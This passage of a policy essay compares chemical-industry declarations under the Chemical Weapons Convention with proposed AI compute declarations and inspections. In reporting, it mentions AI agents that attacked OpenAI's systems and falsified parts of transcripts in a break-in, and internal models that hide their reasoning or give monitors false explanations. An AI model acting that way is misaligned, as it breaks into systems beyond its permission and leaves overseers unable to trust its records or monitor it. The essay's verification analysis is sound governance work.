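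OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could still describe the terms of their work and state whether important material was missing. They found that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

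Some of this resembles managed access in a chemical plant. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. But OPCW inspectors can invoke a treaty when a company wants to narrow their task, while METR's team could only decline or complain in public. The investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions.

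The investigators' evidence is still much better than a company's summary, because they saw the raw records. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, so an inspector could not assume that even an honest company's logs were accurate. There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

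Foreign governments could read the published report, but they did not help choose the investigators or the questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR to make such investigations routine, with companies logging incidents and outside researchers investigating or reviewing the most serious ones. This could give governments better facts if someone had a duty to report those facts to them.

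### What the OPCW can ask of AI companies

The OPCW has its own interest in AI because some models can help design toxic chemicals or plan how to make them. In one experiment, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 member states, includes the experiment among its evidence.

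The group recommends that the Secretariat keep a current list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that give the public access without checking users' identities. The Secretariat "should attempt to raise awareness" of the risks among these companies. It should also partner with AI developers and draw up signs of misuse that national authorities could look for, such as unusual query patterns or anonymous access for sensitive queries. Possible safeguards in the report include identity checks, filters that block attempts to design banned chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

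All of this is outreach. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations or disclose internal safety test results. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for specialists in chemical risks, but they have no duty to tell the OPCW what they find.

The Convention binds only states, and its declarations cover chemicals, not software. A laboratory that clients operate remotely through AI software must appear in a declaration if it makes enough of a listed chemical, like any other laboratory. The company that supplied the model does not have to appear, even if the model worked out every step of the synthesis. The expert group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may reveal only part of what customers are doing when they can combine AI tools with remote laboratories.

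The OPCW's member states have somewhat more power than its staff. Each already has a duty to prevent the misuse of toxic chemicals, and to meet it could require AI companies by law to report suspicious requests to its National Authority. A state that suspects another of harbouring an AI-assisted weapons project can already ask that state's government for clarification. That government would need its own legal power to obtain the developer's query logs, and the Convention would not require it to share them with the state that asked.

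## What an AI declaration on the chemical model would contain

No law in force requires a government to declare its companies' AI work to other states, so the contents of such a declaration have only been proposed. Researchers have written most of these proposals since 2023. They usually assume that states have agreed to limit some kind of AI development, and ask how each state could check that the others were complying. States that only wanted to exchange information could use the same methods with less access.

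### What the proposals take from the Convention

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Their account of the OPCW covers challenge inspections, National Authorities and the Executive Council, where some seats go to the states with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions. It leaves out industry declarations. They draw general lessons, such as the need for verification and for benefits that attract members. They also consider the power to hold challenge inspections crucial to the Convention's effectiveness, which is hard to show because no state has ever requested one.

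*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own use. It cites the OPCW as a precedent for short-notice inspections of data centres and for visits to chip factories. It cites New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year, as a precedent for counting hardware, and the numbered seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material as a precedent for detecting tampering. It also names the IAEA as the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers, but the OPCW seems closer because its inspectors visit competing private firms that have process secrets to protect.

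Nuclear arms control has had more influence on the other technical papers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommended short-notice visits in which inspectors pick chips at random by serial number and check them for tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treated the problem as one between the United States and China, each able to put a major state's resources into cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names its nuclear models in its title, and proposed limiting inspections to the largest groups of chips, partly because of the American drug industry's campaign against the biological protocol.

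Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention the Convention in their review of related work, to note that no challenge inspection has taken place. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use;
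- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The staff-based layers could start with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Like the chemical system, the paper separates checking that declared activity is what the state says it is from checking that there is no undeclared activity.

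Two other papers from 2025 use the Convention more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with notes, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. It cites the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared, and the American implementing act of 1998 as a precedent for binding private companies. The act is a good precedent, but the 97 facilities are a weaker one because they existed to make weapons, and a data centre is more like the thousands of commercial plants that states also declare.

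*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to the industry system. It describes the schedules, annual declarations, trade audits and challenge inspections, then proposes similar tools for computing, including automatic reports from chips, receipts for computing used, cloud companies' records of verified customers, and audits of large data centres. Its claim that the OPCW's tools make a weapons programme difficult to hide is too strong given the case of Syria.

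Taken together, these papers borrow mostly from the Convention's emergency powers and its rules for weapons plants. They draw much less on the routine reports that governments have collected from private firms since the 1990s.

### Chemical elements and their AI counterparts

The table fills in the missing parts. "Own construction" marks a pairing made for this comparison and not taken from a paper.

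| Chemical system | AI counterpart | Origin of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules, ordered by danger and peaceful use | Tiers of AI activity, ordered the same way | Own construction |
| Thresholds in kilograms or tonnes | Training compute in FLOP, with one figure for declaration and a higher one for inspection | Compute limits: Wasil and colleagues on verification methods, Scher and Thiergart. Two figures: own construction |
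| Plant sites | Data centres with more than a set number of AI chips | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Annual reports and forecasts | Quarterly reports on chips and their use, with notice before a very large run | Register of chip use: Scher and Thiergart. Timetable: own construction |
| National Authority | A national AI office that collects companies' figures and escorts inspectors | Own construction |
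| Facility agreement | A written agreement for each data centre on rooms, cameras and records | Own construction |
| Managed access | Inspectors check randomly chosen racks of chips and see no code or models | Random racks: *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Rest: own construction |
| Trade cross-checks | Comparison of chip makers' sales, customs records and data centres' stocks | Customs records: Wasil and colleagues on verification methods. Three-way comparison: own construction |
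| Challenge inspection | Short-notice inspection of a suspected data centre | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |

The schedules are the hardest part to fill in. The top tier might cover activity that has little peaceful use and that states could agree is dangerous, such as letting AI systems build their successors without human control. Very large training runs could form the second tier. The lowest tier would cover data centres that mostly serve customers but have enough chips for such a run, much as states declare ordinary organic chemical plants because of their equipment. States have not agreed on any of these tiers, and the top one would probably take the longest to negotiate.

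The thresholds are easier to set, because legislators have already chosen some. States could declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the European figure, and admit inspectors for runs above 10²⁶, the Californian one. Schedule 2 has the same tenfold gap between its declaration and inspection thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so members would need a quick procedure for changing both numbers.

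A developer often rents its chips from a cloud company, sometimes in another country. On the chemical model, the state where the data centre is located would declare the data centre, as it would a foreign-owned plant. That state's law would have to make the cloud company report the chips and the developer report the training run. Otherwise, either could leave out figures and truthfully say that the other had them.

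The trade cross-check might work better for chips than for chemicals. Few factories can make advanced chips, and every chip can have its own serial number, whereas a tonne of thiodiglycol looks like any other tonne. If manufacturers report shipping 150,000 chips to a country whose data centres declare 100,000, its government would need to account for the other 50,000. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last report in a series on security hardware for AI chips, proposes an international register of chip factories, chips and data centres to support such tracking. It also proposes that inspectors test a random sample of new chips. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised chips into its output and inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of the compromised chips. Chips sold before the register opened would be harder to trace.

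### Five things a state could declare

Chips are the easiest item to check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Inspectors might verify the location of future chips by timing their responses to signals from servers in known places, provided nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip. A chip count resembles a chemical plant's declared capacity. It shows how much computing a country could do, but not what the chips are being used for.

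Training compute is closer to tonnage produced. Another state can learn from it that a company has carried out a run of a certain size, which it cannot learn from a chip count. But the figure comes from the company's own logs, and an inspector who arrives after the run has finished will find the same chips running other work.

A worried government would learn most directly from test results on dangerous capabilities, but these are also the easiest to get wrong. The government would need to know that the company had tested the model it actually uses, and that the tests were good enough to reveal what the model can do. Some chips can already run test code approved by both sides while keeping the model hidden from the tester. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips are secure enough against a well-funded state, and they consider the science of testing immature. A hostile reader could also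 learn from a detailed result which weapons-related tasks a stolen model would be good at.

Safeguards are hard to quantify, although some companies have started to try. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well the company oversees its AI agents, along with how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how it divides its compute between uses. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

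Figures like these depend on definitions, as chemical declarations depend on what counts as "production". In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition of compute spent on making models more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to avoid a limit, so they count doubtful cases as capability work. A declaration system would need a similar rule for doubtful cases, or two honest companies could report the same research under different headings.

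METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much of the relevant evidence may be secret. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. A foreign government would have to decide how much to trust METR, as it now decides how much to trust the OPCW on tonnages it never sees.

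Incident reports need no common unit of measurement and can be useful within hours. But an inspector cannot easily find an incident that a company chose not to record. Whistleblowers and staff interviews, two of the layers described by Baker and colleagues, are probably the best check on such omissions. They are weakest where the government itself wants incidents kept secret and can punish people who talk.

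A first declaration should therefore cover chips, training compute and incidents. Inspectors can count the chips and use the count to check the declared compute, while incident reports would cover dangers that can't be seen from either number. Test results and safeguards matter more, but states would struggle to verify them now.

### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure that lies between compute and capability. On 30 November 2026 its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with adequate safeguards required before each further step (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) had argued eight days earlier for comparing developers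 by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible token. If the correct token always gets a probability of one half, as in a coin toss, perplexity is 2, and if it always gets one quarter, perplexity is 4. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better. Researchers also call the measurement pretraining loss because they take it after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

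Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). That loss is equivalent to a perplexity of about 2 if it is calculated with natural logarithms. Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be, and he proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

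Pretraining loss is attractive for a declaration because it is a single number that changes before anyone knows what a new model is good for. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI published the figures in November, but a quarterly declaration could have given governments some evidence of the change by the summer.

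Comparing companies is harder because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which other companies do not have, and because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 320, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and the second model looks better although it is not. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing their loss per token would mislead in this way. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but someone would still have to choose a common test text and keep it secret, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well.

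Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems or behaving well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, which shows how much this later stage can add.

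Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

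Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be below the limit. They still think the limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

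These objections are weaker against declaring perplexity than against capping it, because a company gains little by distorting a number that has no consequences. The incentive would return if a low score led to inspections. Secrecy seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect, since both companies published the figures even though Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. So far, though, the proposal is for promises between companies, and no government would receive or check the figures.

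### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company's software keeps it at 40 per cent of that rate on average, a share known as utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run exceeds both the European and the Californian thresholds. The company reports it to its national AI office, which declares it abroad. Inspectors then visit the data centre and find 150,000 chips.

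| | Declared run | All 150,000 chips at the same rate for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Chip-hours | 216 million | 324 million |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Inspectors can detect undeclared chips without reading every serial number. If a third of the chips are missing from the declared list and the inspectors check 12 at random, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that is undeclared. They must choose the racks themselves, because a sample drawn from the company's own list would contain only declared chips. No sample would reveal chips in a building that the inspectors never enter.

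The extra 50,000 chips prove that the declared stock is wrong, but the declared run could still be correct. The company may have installed the chips after the run ended, kept them as spares or used them to answer customers' questions. It may also have spread the declared run over all 150,000 chips at 27 per cent utilisation, which gives the same total. More worryingly, it may have used the extra chips for a second, secret run. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could have supplied about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 90 days, enough to cross the Californian threshold on their own.

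To settle the question, the inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the company has to show only that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The extra chips had 108 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million at 40 per cent utilisation. Suppose delivery notes, customer bills and job records account for 80 million. The remaining 28 million could have supplied 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁵ if the company had somehow reached 60 per cent. That rules out a secret run above the Californian threshold at this site, but not one above the European threshold. The company could also have combined the spare hours with chips elsewhere, so the inspectors would need the same accounts from its other large data centres.

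This is the mass balance of a chemical inspection, with hours in place of tonnes, and it has the same weakness, because a company could invent customers to account for the missing hours. Electricity bills provide a partial check, since working chips draw much more power than idle ones. The wiring provides another, because a large training run needs fast links between thousands of chips. Chips serving customers can work in small groups, of 128 for example, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. If inspectors found the 50,000 extra chips wired in small groups, they would have good evidence, without reading any code, that the chips had not been training a large model together. The strongest check would be to repeat part of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no such data centre exists yet.

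During the visit, the company could hide its training data, code, model design and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It could also cover customers' names on the bills, as the West German plant did in its trial inspection. It would have to reveal how many chips it has, and a competitor would learn from the utilisation figure how efficient its engineers are. The declaration could reveal less by giving compute in broad ranges, as Schedule 3 declarations do for tonnages, and leaving the exact figures at the site.

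The inspectors would leave knowing a good deal about the size of the company's work and almost nothing about what its model can do.

### Who should receive the data

A declaration could go to a rival state, a group of states or a new international body. Past treaties may inform that choice. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They distinguished three kinds of inspector: those the parties send to each other, those who work for an organisation the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

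In treaties between two states, 95 per cent of verification mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors and 4.9 per cent on an institution's. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent relied on an institution's inspectors. These shares are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms in the first group and 18 of 38 in the second, so the second group is small, and several mechanisms may come from one treaty. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as the parties did. The data record negotiators' choices and do not measure which inspectors caught more cheating.

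A rival state has the strongest motive to read a declaration closely, and can check it against intelligence from its spies and satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring a private company's plant. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a Hercules factory in Utah while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. But an AI company would fear that a rival government might pass information to its competitors, so a direct exchange between rival states would probably have to be limited to chip counts and rough totals. Such an exchange can also end abruptly, as when Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty six months later.

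A group of friendly states could share much more, including test results and details of incidents, because its members already exchange secrets. This sharing would mostly reassure governments that were not very worried. A wider group that included rivals would be more useful, but each member would report only what it was willing to show the member it trusted least.

An international body avoids some of this by holding the details and giving each government a short list, as the OPCW does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. They would model its technical work on the nuclear test ban's organisation, which runs a network of 337 monitoring facilities. The new body would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud use. Anomalies would automatically trigger challenge inspections, so that no state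 had to accuse another.

The automatic trigger is a sensible answer to the Convention's unused challenge inspections, but it would be hard to set. The 50,000 extra chips have several innocent explanations, and a body that sent a team after every such finding would soon run short of inspectors and exhaust its members' patience. The body would also take years to set up and need enough money to keep working when payments were late. It would still be the best of the three recipients for the detailed data, because a company's competitors and their governments would see the least. Until the body is running, the United States and China could exchange chip counts directly.

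Britain's proposed Manchester Compact belongs with the groups of states. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

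The second and third aims could grow into declarations and inspections, but the Compact as announced has no thresholds or reporting forms. It also does not specify whether a report made to one government would reach the others, who would employ the independent experts, or whether they would have a right of entry. Some of this may be settled soon, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute could do some of a technical secretariat's work, but it answers to the British government, whereas OPCW staff may not take instructions from any state.

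Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The American chemical declaration was three years late because the United States joined the treaty before it could compel companies to report, and a British AI declaration could be delayed for the same reason. A larger obstacle is outside Britain's control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board, and most of the companies whose figures other governments would want are in those two countries.

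## Where AI developers differ from chemical plants

Chemical industry declarations are a useful model for AI only if AI developers resemble chemical plants in the ways that matter for reporting and inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* finds close parallels because both fields involve threats that are dispersed and hard to see. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with several kinds of weapon, calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". It argues that chemical weapons need facilities that leave physical traces, whereas developers can copy a model instantly and train one in secret.

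The comparison with chemical plants holds for only some parts of an AI developer's declaration. Inspectors can count chips much as they measure a tank of phosgene, but they cannot count a model's capabilities.

### No agreed forbidden act

A declaration of thiodiglycol can reassure other governments because the Convention forbids the use they fear, making mustard gas. If a government declared that one of its companies had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the declaration could not show that the company had stayed within the rules, because no treaty forbids a run of that size. A foreign ministry would learn only that the run was large, and might worry more.

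*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines as one of the conditions that help arms control succeed. Governments drew such a line for chemical weapons in 1925, when they banned the use of poison gas, long before they had declarations. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that chemical weapons bring disgrace while leading in AI brings prestige, so a state that holds back on AI looks weak. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that agreement on norms mattered in all four.

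States sometimes exchange information even when nothing is banned. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell each other about transfers of arms and dual-use goods, and about some export licences they have refused, but each decides for itself what to export. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Exchanges like these make surprises less likely, but they are less reassuring than evidence that a rival is keeping a promise.

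States may be starting to agree on a limit for military AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Company declarations would be poor evidence of compliance, since a count of chips does not show whether an officer approved a strike. The British Prime Minister's Office has announced a principle closer to what developers do, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but nobody has yet defined "control" precisely enough for companies to report it in a declaration.

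Baker and colleagues caution that proving a model stayed below a limit does not prove that the limit was the right one, so even a precise rule could miss the danger. Until states agree on at least one forbidden act, declarations could mostly confirm outsiders' estimates of the size of another country's AI work.

### When the secret is the capability

In 1989, West German inspectors could check tonnages without seeing the reaction conditions, because only the plant's production method was secret. The most important fact about an AI model, however, is what it can do, which is also what the company sells and what rivals want to know.

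The political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspections must reveal enough about a state's weapons for others to trust an agreement, but not so much that they endanger the state being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to AI and concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, so states could accept inspections that reveal more than they would like.

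The best reply is to declare whatever can be disclosed without revealing the secret. That includes most information about chips and chip-hours, and some facts about risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that developers can publish general details about risks without harming security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. A company gives little away by admitting that its model can help a beginner break into computers if anyone can get the same help from a competitor's product. This argument is weakest for the world's most advanced model, which is the one other governments would most want to know about.

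Technology might eventually allow a test that reveals only whether a model passed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips. Physical inspection is ready now, but secure hardware that could prove how a company trained or tested a model still needs research. Ansari also considers perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally incompatible. Even a bare "fail" on a test for dangerous abilities would reveal to a rival that those abilities exist.

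The need for such tests will probably grow anyway. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) predicts that states will care more about observing each other's models as the models contribute more to military power. It also says it is hard for one state to verify that another's models stay within agreed limits.

### A declaration that starts a race

A government that learns of a rival's training run on 100,000 chips may urge its own companies to train something larger, whereas declaring a dye works does not prompt neighbouring countries to build one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* points out that arms agreements are harder to sustain when one state's cheating gives others a reason to cheat. A truthful AI declaration could similarly give rivals a reason to train larger models, even though nobody had broken a promise.

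Even without foreign declarations, though, governments already race based on guesses about their rivals' progress, and companies feel competitive pressure too. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both the United States and China backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Sofi recounts how Anthropic, in February 2026, dropped a binding commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards. The company argued that such promises do not work unless competitors make them too.

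Better information can also calm a race. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. A declaration might show that a feared rival had fewer chips than expected, but it would intensify the race if it showed that the rival was far ahead. Experience with chemical declarations doesn't indicate which is more likely, because civilian chemical tonnages do not provoke this kind of competition.

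Reporting compute in ranges would reduce the provocation. If a government declared only that a run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a rival would not know whether to aim for 2 × 10²⁶ or 9 × 10²⁶. Delaying the declaration would help more, because a rival would have little reason to try to match a year-old figure, but it would also make the declaration nearly useless as a warning.

### Thresholds that go out of date

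The Convention's one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol means the same today as it did in 1997, because a tonne still makes the same amount of mustard gas. A compute threshold would be less stable. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Under the Convention's timetable, a government would have until 31 March 2027 to declare a training run that ended in mid-January 2026, more than 14 months earlier. If the trend continued, the largest runs would by then be about five times as big.

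Growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, so that officials can concentrate on the largest models. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Developers can also add abilities without crossing a threshold. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to do this:

- Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than a third of the European threshold.
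- Distillation uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one. A company could keep the teacher to itself and sell only the smaller model, whose own training stayed below the limit.
- A developer can enlarge a model after training a small version.
- It can let a finished model use more compute on each answer, which improves the answers without any more training.

Quarterly reports would reduce the delay, and a rule that counted all the training compute behind a model, including that of its teacher model, would close much of the remaining gap. Changing the threshold quickly may be harder. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update its threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically. The chemical precedent is discouraging: the Convention's members did not change its schedules until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

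The Convention can tolerate slow updates to its schedules because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. If a schedule is outdated, some chemicals may go unreported, but their use as weapons is still illegal. AI declarations would have no general ban like this behind them unless states agreed on a forbidden purpose. The compute that models use to produce answers would also remain a problem, because a limit on training compute does not cover it. Ansari concludes that governments will eventually have to test what models can do, in addition to using compute thresholds.

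### Copied, scattered and unreleased models

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A spy or disloyal employee could carry it abroad without moving any chips, and no customs record would show it. Vermeer found that governments have far more trouble controlling non-physical assets than physical ones, and that effective systems tend to focus on the physical ones.

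OPCW inspectors look for the chemicals and equipment needed to make mustard gas, and do not try to track who knows the recipe. AI inspectors could likewise watch chips, because training a frontier model or serving millions of users takes thousands of them. But a model's weights are closer to a finished product than to a recipe. Someone who steals them can skip the training that inspectors would be watching, and may need few chips to run the model on a small scale. A chip declaration would not reveal this use, or a secret transfer of a model from one government to another.

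Training spread across many sites is a less immediate problem. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents. In one case the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes such a run hard to recognise from its network traffic. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the developers of BLOOM, a model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each.

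Splitting a run in this way evades a threshold for training runs but does not hide the chips. If governments had to declare every site with more than 1,000 chips, a company would need at least 100 undeclared sites to hide 100,000 chips, each site with its own staff and power supply. It is also unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the frontier. Ansari thinks that if it does, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

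A company can create a more pressing gap by training a model in a known data centre and never releasing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the sources, people at the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But public events support the main claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

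A foreign ministry can pay for access to a released model and test it, but it can't do this with an internal model. China's rules don't cover internal models, and foreign governments have no evident way to get California's summaries of internal risks. If the companies keep their strongest models to themselves, other governments will lose their best independent evidence when they have most reason to want it.

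Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant must declare a chemical it makes whether it sells it, stores it or uses it up on site. AI developers could similarly be required to declare a model when they train it or use it internally, instead of when they release it. Other governments would then know that the model existed and roughly how much compute went into it.

Inspectors still would not know what a declared model could do, and tests might not settle the question. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false explanation. By contrast, a drum of thiodiglycol gives the same result whoever samples it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good reason to include internal models in a declaration, though the company was not proposing one.

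### Companies that governments want to protect

Few governments would lie to the OPCW to protect one dye factory among thousands. A government has much stronger reasons to leave information out of a declaration about a frontier AI developer, because the developer may be one of the country's most valuable companies and a supplier to its armed forces.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on a government's own reports. Wasil and colleagues write that Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the programme, employed more than 50,000 people while the Soviet Union belonged to the treaty banning such weapons. Its members began exchanging yearly reports in 1987, but Western governments learned about Biopreparat from a scientist who defected in 1989.

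National totals would also protect company figures less well in AI than in the chemical industry, where each company's figures are hidden among many others. Suppose a country has two frontier developers and declares that together they used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If one used 3 × 10²⁶, it can subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor used 2 × 10²⁶. AI disclosures would have to protect each developer's figures another way, either by reporting ranges or by having a secretariat keep the exact figures confidential.

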